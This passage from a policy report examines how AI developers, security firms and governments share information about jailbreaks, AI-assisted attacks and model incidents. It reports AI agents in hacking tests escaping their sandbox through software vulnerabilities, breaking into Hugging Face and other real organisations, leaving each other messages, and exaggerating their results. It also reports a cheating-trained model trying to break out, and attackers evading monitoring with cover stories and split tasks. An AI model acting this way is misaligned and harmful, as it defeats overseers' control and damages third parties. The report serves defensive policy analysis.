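A central collection of reports would be an obvious target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues raise this objection to their own kind of system and reduce the risk by not storing reports. This would be harder for a clearinghouse, which would need the prompts to grade them and to check fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it could also host shared data for training classifiers.

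Kuszmar's retest suggests that some of the old jailbreaks in the collection would still work for a thief, even though developers should have fixed them by then. A clearinghouse could limit the damage by deleting dangerous answers once specialists had graded them, and by keeping prompts on machines with no internet connection. It would still have to send the method to every affected developer, each of which would then hold a copy. Much of this material is already spread across the developers' own bounty programmes, so the alternative to a central store is several smaller ones of uneven quality. But if one clearinghouse held everything, a single break-in would expose jailbreaks for every major model.

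Checking identities would keep some criminals from submitting reports to learn how the system works. It would also discourage people who want to stay anonymous, perhaps because their testing broke a developer's terms of use. FLARE-AI's designers chose not to check identities, which is easier for a service that does not pay anyone or hold secrets.

#### Who would pay

Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no budget for the clearinghouse. The bounties alone could be expensive. Gleave's own research found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. At OpenAI's current maximum bounty of $50,000, a hundred of them would cost $5 million. Many would be variations on the same idea, so a sensible clearinghouse would pay for far fewer. Its staff would then have to decide which ones were distinct, the problem that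 Google said it could not solve. The clearinghouse would also need specialists in biology, chemistry and hacking, and people to read the reports that turned out not to describe a real flaw.

If developers funded the clearinghouse, it would depend on the companies whose failures it was supposed to publish. A large developer could threaten to withdraw its money after the clearinghouse published embarrassing figures. Public funding would avoid that problem, and CISA already sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes. But a government that funded the work might expect to hear about jailbreaks before anyone else. Combining public and developer funding would probably be safer than relying on either alone.

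#### Developers who do not answer

Nothing obliges a developer to cooperate with a clearinghouse. CERT/CC had a long record and good contacts when it sent the two jailbreaks to vendors in 2025, but its public note contains a statement from only one of seven vendors.

Coordinators of ordinary vulnerabilities can put pressure on a silent vendor by publishing after a deadline, and Project Zero's results suggest that this works. A clearinghouse for dangerous jailbreaks would have a weaker threat, because nobody responsible would publish a method that still produced instructions for a biological weapon. It could instead disclose only that a serious jailbreak had gone unrepaired for 60 days. That might worry a developer's business customers and insurers, but a company willing to ignore the report might also tolerate the publicity.

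Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect pressure from regulators and fear of lawsuits to persuade developers to join the clearinghouse. They also see it as a possible basis for compulsory repair deadlines, which legislators would have to create. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of some serious incidents, but FLARE-AI does not produce reports in the form regulators need. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone has been hurt also may not count as an incident.

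## What AI developers and security firms tell each other about attackers

Developers would learn from a jailbreak clearinghouse how people could misuse their models, but not who is already doing so. Large developers therefore employ threat-intelligence teams to look for spies and criminals among their own users. Security firms look for the same people on victims' networks, where they find different evidence.

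### Two views of the same attacker

An AI developer sees the accounts, the prompts and the code the model wrote, often before an attack begins. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a social media company usually notices a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see the operators still choosing targets and drafting material. Anthropic can no longer see the campaign once it goes live. A security firm usually starts after the damage is done, with a strange program on a laptop and the server it contacts, and has to work backwards to the people responsible.

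The two views overlapped in the case of a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for attackers who misuse AI.) The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic found that the group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. An investigator with an infected laptop would have found only one version. The group also broke into companies that run hotel wifi and redirected guests to servers that offered them malware. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team had already described this method in July 2026. Anthropic added that the group was looking for Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, among others.

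Security firms find it hard to tell from outside whether an attacker used AI. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity described a hacking group it calls UTA0388, which is believed to be linked to China. According to The Stack, Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it. It based its judgment on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions that a person would have been unlikely to make. A developer could settle the question by finding the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published the same month, reports that the company banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing (sending fraudulent messages to steal passwords or plant malware). Those accounts may have belonged to UTA0388.

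The developer's evidence is weak in a different way, because it contains many claims by the model that nobody has checked. In an espionage case that Anthropic made public in November 2025, Claude's reports to the attackers often exaggerated its results and sometimes included passwords that did not work. A model's report that it has broken into a bank is therefore poor evidence of a break-in, but the bank or a security firm working for it can check whether one happened.

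Google runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for customers. Google's analysts can therefore compare a suspicious Gemini account with evidence from a victim's network without negotiating an agreement with another company. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on both kinds of evidence.

### Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024

The first well-known exchange between a developer and a security team became public in February 2024. Microsoft's analysts were already tracking five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI used information from Microsoft to identify and close accounts belonging to these groups, which had used its models for fairly ordinary work such as translating documents, researching targets, correcting code and drafting phishing messages.

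Microsoft and OpenAI published their findings on the same day. Neither reported a major attack that depended on AI, and OpenAI thought its models gave attackers only limited help beyond what existing tools offered. That assessment is now badly out of date. Microsoft knew who the attackers were, while OpenAI could see what they typed into its models, and this division of labour has lasted.

The exchange was also easier to arrange than most because Microsoft and OpenAI had less reason to distrust each other. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied much of its computing power.

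### One espionage case from detection to publication

The November 2025 case involved a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company found the group in mid-September and what it did next.

**Detection.** The attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing customers' defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked until the sustained activity set off Anthropic's monitoring. At its peak the group was making several requests a second, far more than a person could type. Anthropic credits its own detection and mentions no tip from a security firm, so at this stage it had neither received nor shared any information about the attack.

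**Linking accounts.** Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the operation extended. It does not explain how it linked the accounts, but its later investigations suggest which clues it usually relies on. It traced about 70 fake news sites to one operator because they shared a hosting set-up, and it connected two Chinese surveillance operations through a shared exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's real internet address. A security firm can help if it recognises an address from an earlier attack. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Anthropic could notice that overlap only because somebody had recorded the earlier attacks.

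Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them rather than waiting for the full list. Waiting would have revealed more about the group but given it more time to steal data. A ban doesn't remove the access attackers already have to victims' systems. In one break-in, Claude had created a hidden user account on the victim's database, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams.

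**Notifying victims and partners.** The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities during the ten days. It has not published the notices, but a useful one would list which systems Claude had reached, when, and with whose password. The victim could check this against its own records and tell Anthropic which of Claude's claims were true.

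Klein said Anthropic also gave indicators to technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. A security firm that receives an attacker's server address can search all its customers' records for it. This may reveal victims Anthropic did not know about, for instance because the group attacked them without using Claude.

Anthropic published its account on 13 November, about two months after detecting the break-ins. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The 13-page report contained no indicators of compromise, and it did not name a victim or a security firm that had confirmed the break-ins.

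### Where the leads came from in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report is far longer, at 154 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. It covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, fraud and weapons design. The table shows what information passed between Anthropic and outsiders in six of the cases.

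| Case | Scale | Source of the lead | What outsiders received or confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage, GTG-20006 | More than 20 organisations targeted | Not stated | Microsoft had published the hotel wifi method |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | About 200 organisations' data taken through one supplier | Not stated | Victims, authorities and industry partners notified |
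| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts on a local radio station | All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project | The same project confirmed who was involved |
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts at a time | OpenAI | No outside confirmation stated |
| Surveillance company S2T | More than 255 fake accounts prepared | Not stated | Capabilities matched a brochure that journalists described in 2023 |
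| Fake dating apps | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | Not stated | Apple, Google and other AI developers received details |

Neither of the tips in the table came from a security firm. OpenAI noticed that people it had banned were returning to ChatGPT, and it alerted Anthropic. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share such information. In most of the propaganda and weapons cases, Anthropic credits its own detection or investigations. Security firms appear mainly as recipients of indicators, or as publishers of earlier research that helped Anthropic recognise a group. They may have supplied more leads than this suggests, because a firm can have good reasons to avoid public credit.

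One of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. The attacker also appeared to search published bounty reports for information about targets. Anthropic could see the claim in the attacker's conversations, but only HackerOne or the two companies could check whether the payments were real.

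In another case, threat intelligence included possible vulnerabilities, which would normally be reported through vulnerability disclosure. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown vulnerabilities, and one of its automated processes produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month. A developer that discovers such a group may therefore learn about vulnerabilities before the vendors do. Anthropic said it had banned the accounts and increased its monitoring. Its description of the case does not mention telling the vendors, though it said more generally that it had shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate. The vendors would need the technical details to fix the vulnerabilities, and could make little use of the attackers' names.

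#### OpenAI's and Google's latest reports

OpenAI now publishes individual cases as well as longer collections. Its August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index that portrayed Russia favourably. The campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences.

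In October OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts belonging to one Russian and one Iranian operation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. OpenAI passed information about both operations to the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

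The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Few outside investigators see a propaganda operation's internal paperwork, so the reports were valuable evidence of how the operation worked. They were weaker evidence of what it had achieved, since people reporting to their boss have a reason to exaggerate.

The September and November 2026 editions of Google's threat tracker both cover misuse of Gemini and of other companies' AI tools. Google has also reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. Google did not need a separate security firm for the lead or the analysis. That saves time, but outsiders would have more reason to accept that AI wrote the exploit if a second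 company agreed.

### Can defenders use the public reports?

Security professionals criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report as soon as it appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it gave defenders nothing to act on, because it had no indicators and the attackers had used standard tools that security products could already detect. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer the news site's technical questions.

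*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation attacked with the same tools, from the same computers, could have used indicators to infer that it was another victim of the campaign. If the tools are as common as Beaumont said, finding them proves little, so the addresses of the group's computers would have been more useful.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators "within private circles" and did not want to give them to the general public. Private sharing is normal during an investigation, and it reaches the security companies that protect many smaller organisations, but it does less for organisations that those companies don't protect. The usual reason for secrecy is that attackers will change their methods if they learn what gave them away. That reason was weaker by November, because Anthropic had closed the accounts two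 months earlier and so the group knew that somebody had noticed. Publishing old server addresses would have revealed little more to the group, although describing Anthropic's detection methods might have revealed more.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said defenders still did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up or how often people had to step in. Prompts, code samples and examples of failure would have helped, but some of the prompts could also teach others how to misuse Claude.

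#### What changed by September 2026

Anthropic addressed much of the criticism in its next big report. The report lists indicators for most of the hacking cases, such as internet addresses, malware names and Telegram groups, and has an appendix on the skills that attackers wrote for their AI agents. It also contains snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

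The fake dating apps show how Anthropic now divides information between the public, app stores and other AI developers. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps on which Claude posed as over 4,700 people. Anthropic published the studio's domain names, a server address, two identifiers for its mobile apps and ten of the brand names. It sent Apple and Google the details of how the apps got past their reviewers instead of publishing them, because those two companies could act on the details and other fraudsters could have copied the methods. It told other AI developers how the studio had used their models to edit pictures and suggest replies. This division is sensible and gives the public enough information to recognise the apps.

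However, some of the lists are of little use on an ordinary company's network. For several Chinese surveillance operations, the indicators are document templates, official vocabulary and the types of people under surveillance. A hospital cannot search its firewall records for these, but they may still be valuable to the few readers who are AI developers and can look for them in their users' prompts.

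Even an internet address that attackers did use can mislead defenders if many people share it. Suppose 1,000 people use the same VPN exit on a given day and five of them belong to the group. If they all visit a website equally often, a defender who treats every visit from that address as an attack will be wrong 99.5 per cent of the time. The address is therefore more useful for choosing which visits to inspect than for deciding which to block.

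GTG-20006 also made file fingerprints less useful, because its AI agents could change a program as soon as a security product recognised it. Anthropic argues that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now do this faster than defenders can write new detections. A hotel that knows attackers are tampering with wifi settings can still check its own settings, whichever version of the malware is circulating.

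Malpedia, a reference library on malware maintained by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists the September report and 37 of Anthropic's names for attackers. The listing makes it easier to connect Anthropic's findings with other research, but it does not show that anyone has used those findings to stop an attack.

### Privacy and stolen accounts

To find attackers, a developer has to examine what its users write. Automated systems sort the conversations first, and investigators then read some of them, including those of people who turn out to have done nothing wrong. Sharing the results can also expose private data, because an attacker's prompts may contain data stolen from victims. But a developer can usually warn a security firm about a server address without sharing the conversation in which it appeared.

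The account used in an attack may belong to a victim. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and related organisations entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. An API key is a code that lets a program use the model and charges the owner's account. The activist rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. If Anthropic had simply passed on the account names as indicators, it would have pointed other companies towards the people whose keys had been stolen.

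Some business customers arrange for a developer to keep no record of their prompts, often for good reasons such as protecting patients' data. Attackers can use the same arrangement to hide what they are doing. After a safety classifier blocked a worrying request, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to its models and used a no-record arrangement to hide the content. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic argues that it must retain some data to offer its strongest biological capabilities safely, but this would also mean keeping more sensitive material from legitimate laboratories.

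Firms and governments that receive shared information can misuse it too. Stephanie Crowe, who heads the Australian Cyber Security Centre, said that Australia had passed rules allowing information from industry to be used only for security purposes, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge*. She also said that companies often hear nothing about whether their information was useful. A developer could ask a security firm for this feedback, because without it the developer cannot tell a good lead from a bad one.

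### Who was behind the keyboard?

In its November 2025 case, Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein cited the group's overlap with earlier hackers and its choice of targets, which matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop work for a Chinese holiday. The hours are weak evidence, since anyone can keep them, and the overlap is stronger. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose, so outsiders cannot fully judge the conclusion.

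Sceptics asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model that its developer monitors. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they might have wanted attention, perhaps to send Washington a message. Claude may also have been better at the job than the alternatives, and the group may have expected its cover story to hold, so the choice of model does not establish who the hackers were.

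In September 2026 Anthropic was more explicit about its uncertainty. It had only low confidence that the people behind a campaign to recruit Uyghurs in Syria were contractors for Chinese state security rather than officials. It was highly confident about two Iranian surveillance units. In a separate set of Iranian propaganda cases, users had repeatedly named their own institutions, and public sources supported some of what they said. But users can lie about themselves. Anthropic believed that one user who claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence industry was working with a Chinese arms maker.

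Because of AI, investigators can no longer assume that a highly sophisticated attack probably came from a government. Anthropic found lone activists and criminals running campaigns that would once have needed a skilled team. In a separate study of 832 accounts banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones more in how they coordinated the work than in their technical skill.

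A warning can be worth sharing even when the culprit is uncertain. David Imbordino, who leads cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said at a conference covered by GovCIO that agencies should share as much as they can with industry, even when they are less confident, because attacks now move so fast. This makes sense for a suspicious server address, which a defender can check with little effort, but a public accusation against a government or a named company needs much better evidence.

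### Models that nobody monitors

When attackers run a model on their own computers, its developer loses the evidence it would get from their prompts and has no account to close. Anyone can run an open-weight model this way, because its weights are public and can be downloaded.

Some of the groups in Anthropic's report were already partly independent of Claude. A consultant in Mali used it to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban stopped only further design work. A Chinese military researcher connected targeting software to a privately hosted model. The platform for virologists used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse.

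OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) also reports that attackers seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use different models for different stages of their work. Each developer then sees only part of the operation, and nobody sees the part that runs locally.

As attackers move more of their work to private computers, investigators will depend more on security firms, which can still find malware and stolen data on victims' networks. Like Volexity, these firms will often have to guess whether AI was involved. Developers' reports will also be less representative of attackers, because those who hide most carefully will be missing. Some governments may already be missing from the reports. Saade said that in the Chinese hackers' place she would have built a private system.

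### The commercial value of alarm

Companies that publish threat reports often sell protection against the threats. On the day of its November 2026 report, Google published a companion announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which describes the shift to autonomous attacks and invites readers to see how a Google product uses Gemini to stop them. Anthropic argued in its November 2025 report that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. Either claim could be correct, but both companies gain if customers are worried enough to buy.

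Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta also had a stake, since it published open-weight models. The accusation does not explain why Anthropic would invent an attack that made its own product look dangerous, though a company can exaggerate a real one.

Anthropic's figure that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work excludes building the system that controlled Claude, which Klein described as the hardest part and the work of people. He estimated that without AI the operation would have needed a team of about ten. AI therefore saved the attackers a lot of labour, but the operation was far from autonomous.

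Press coverage can exaggerate further. CyberScoop wrote that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had described about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins. The Washington Examiner wrote that scientists in the September 2026 report had used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic had described research that could serve either medicine or weapons, and said of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

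Some of what developers publish works against their commercial interest. Anthropic admitted that Claude had helped one Chinese surveillance operation across many sessions without its safeguards intervening. It also rated eight of its nine propaganda cases on the Breakout Scale, an outside measure that runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. Four of the eight scored one or two, and none scored above four. Anthropic would probably have left those ratings out if it wanted only to frighten people.

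OpenAI gave the Russian operation in Latin America a five, the highest rating of any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny. The scale measures how far the whole operation spread, and ChatGPT produced little of the material the operation published. Readers could easily mistake the rating for a measure of how much harm AI caused.

Anthropic also chose its September cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical of misuse. The cases are good evidence of what some attackers can now do, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely it is to face such an attacker, which it would need to know before buying more protection.

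## Information sharing among competing AI developers and with governments

An attacker banned by one AI developer can open an account with another the same day, so developers have reason to warn each other. OpenAI did this when it told Anthropic about the political posts in Kenya. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which gives its members a private channel for such warnings.

### What the Forum's members agreed to

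In June 2026 the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks, tampering with training data and other ways around a model's safeguards.
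- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Members can share indicators, attack methods and information about suspected attackers.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

Writing propaganda through an ordinary account does not clearly fall under any of these headings, although returning after a ban might count as unauthorised access.

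Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange the information in confidence. This protects them from leaks, but a detailed jailbreak report can still show competitors how a company's classifiers work, which is valuable intellectual property. Antitrust law also restricts cooperation between competitors, and a discussion about a dangerous capability could turn into an agreement to delay a product. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but does not explain how.

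The same update reports that members have "successfully shared" information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

The update does not give the number of warnings members sent, how long they took to arrive or how many led to a repair. The number alone would not be very informative, because a member could send hundreds of trivial reports. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, made a similar point to Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), where he asked for sharing to focus on "signal rather than volume". The Forum could instead publish the typical time between one member discovering a serious flaw and the last member fixing it, which would reveal almost nothing to attackers.

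Many important developers are outside the Forum, including xAI (now SpaceXAI), Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The jailbreak that David Kuszmar reported to CERT/CC worked on eight services, and a warning sent only through the Forum would not have reached the developers of three of them, xAI (which makes Grok), DeepSeek and Mistral.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading developers. Chinese companies will probably be the hardest to include. Meserole warned Congress that foreign rivals could speed up their AI development through distillation (training one model on another's answers). He also asked for clearer guidance on what export-control law allows companies to share.

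### When does it pay to warn a rival?

Suppose company A finds a jailbreak that works on its own model and on company B's. A can fix its own model. If A doesn't tell B, there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody will use the jailbreak on B's model and cause a serious incident. The incident would cost B $10 million. It would also cost A $4 million, because customers and legislators would trust every AI developer less.

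A could prevent the incident by warning B, but this would cost A $2 million. Half of that cost comes from helping a competitor improve its product, and the other half is the expected cost of embarrassment if people learn that A's model had the same weakness.

A's expected loss from staying silent is only $1.2 million (30 per cent of $4 million), so A says nothing if it considers only its own losses. But the two companies' combined expected loss from A's silence is $4.2 million, more than twice the cost of the warning. B would gladly pay A for the warning, but it doesn't know that A has one to give.

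The calculation changes if the companies expect to find more shared weaknesses. Each warning A sends leaves it $0.8 million worse off, while each one it receives saves it $3 million. If each company finds half of the weaknesses, sharing gains A an average of $1.1 million per weakness. If B would stop sharing after discovering that A had withheld a warning, A should send the warning as long as it expects at least one more exchange.

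But B may not notice when A withholds a warning, because a company that withholds one looks the same as a company that has found nothing. If B noticed only one withheld warning in ten, A would benefit from honesty only if it expected more than seven further exchanges.

Sharing can also fail when one company finds most of the shared weaknesses. With these figures, a company that found more than about 79 per cent of them would lose money by taking part. A leading developer may therefore see little benefit in admitting smaller companies that would mostly receive warnings, even though those companies may need the warnings most.

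Reporting anonymously spares A the embarrassment and lowers its cost to $1 million. That is less than the $1.2 million it expects to lose by staying silent, so A would send the warning even if the companies never dealt with each other again. However, B cannot ask an anonymous sender for the details it needs to reproduce the jailbreak, or send A a warning in return. In a group of six, B might also guess who sent the report. An intermediary that knew the sender's name and kept it secret could pass on questions and notice which companies never contributed.

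The figures are invented, and different ones would give different answers. For example, embarrassment could cost a company far more than $1 million just before it goes public.

### The disclosures of July 2026

A company can also disclose information publicly instead of sharing it privately. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after its models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems.

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack with some safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents in a closed test environment, where they could install software only through Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. They exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory to reach the internet, then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

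The table combines the dates from OpenAI's August technical report and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a vulnerability in Artifactory to JFrog |
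| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
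| 23 July | Anthropic begins to search its own test records |
| 27 July | Anthropic contacts the organisations its models had broken into |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |

The two companies solved the case by comparing indicators. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had left on an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, and had seen the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Once OpenAI knew what to ask, the comparison took less than a day. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face, thinking it might be a victim.

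Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Claude did not have to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. In the most serious incident, Claude took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

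The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. They learned of the break-ins less than a week after OpenAI's announcement, and might never have found out without it.

The published details also helped research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes simulated tests that drew partly on the OpenAI incident. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating tried to break out and attack simulated outside systems. Several of Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to adopt stricter rules, such as cutting off internet access by default and confirming before each test that it is off.

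These benefits are good evidence for open disclosure, but the case is weaker evidence about whether companies will volunteer bad news. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so silence would have been risky. OpenAI does sometimes disclose incidents without a victim announcing them first. The day before its announcement, it had described another model that escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The model's post was public, though, so an outsider could have found it.

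Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose its incidents, because its victims had noticed nothing. But disclosing second was less damaging, because OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity. Anthropic's announcement also listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that its newest model had stopped when it identified the target as real.

#### A warning that could have come in May

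The Forum's agreement lists autonomous behaviour among the capabilities of concern, so OpenAI could have warned the other members when its staff first saw an agent on the internet. Anthropic might then have found its April break-ins up to two months earlier.

A sharing agreement can't help much when the people who would share the information don't yet have it. OpenAI would have had to understand the problem before sharing it, but the managers who handled the Artifactory failure in early July did not realise that agents in separate tests were leaving each other messages and using the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response.

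OpenAI told JFrog about the first vulnerability within about a day of investigating the failure. Reporting a fault in another company's software was a familiar task with an obvious recipient, but there was no such routine for telling competitors that a model had behaved alarmingly.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in a statement that OpenAI (2026) published with its first announcement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Hugging Face's business depends on openly shared models, so he would probably say this anyway, but the search at Anthropic supports his point.

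### Government channels in the United States

A company that warns a government doesn't directly help a rival, but it may worry that the information will become public or lead to an investigation. The US government has mostly tried to encourage voluntary reports through several overlapping channels.

In January 2025, CISA published a voluntary playbook that explains how AI developers and the organisations that use their products can share information about incidents (CISA, 2025). CISA has since lost some of its influence. By November 2026, the White House had left the agency out of its public discussions of a new AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported experts' warnings that the task force could struggle to work with the operators of essential services without CISA.

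The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a more permanent arrangement, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI (AI-ISAC). Many industries already have an ISAC, a body through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. In the last known update, from February 2026, a CISA official called the AI-ISAC an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

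Some people would rather not build a new centre. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing ones, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. Both speak for organisations that already run such channels. They are probably right about speed, but relying on an existing group can also preserve its gaps, such as the absence of some developers from the Forum.

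In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to form a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that by mid-July the White House had set up a group of AI developers and providers of essential services. The group includes makers of open-source models, though the White House did not name the companies. It deals with weaknesses that AI finds in other software, so it is unclear whether news of a banned account would belong there.

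In 2024 MITRE, the research non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, opened a scheme for sharing anonymised reports of AI incidents. Anonymity should reduce the fear of embarrassment, but the length of the ATLAS form may still deter people from reporting.

On 12 November, the White House task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

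### A law that expires on 11 December

These voluntary channels work better if companies know that sharing will not get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share cyber threat indicators with the federal government or each other. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted in March that the administration's AI plans relied heavily on the cooperation this law makes possible.

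The law expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods in temporary funding bills, the latest of which extends it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend it through 2035.

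Members of both parties support a long extension, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it over an issue that has little to do with sharing indicators. He wants the law to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

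Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" from the law's uncertain status. He thought it might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That could matter more for AI developers than for security firms, because many of the developers' arrangements are new.

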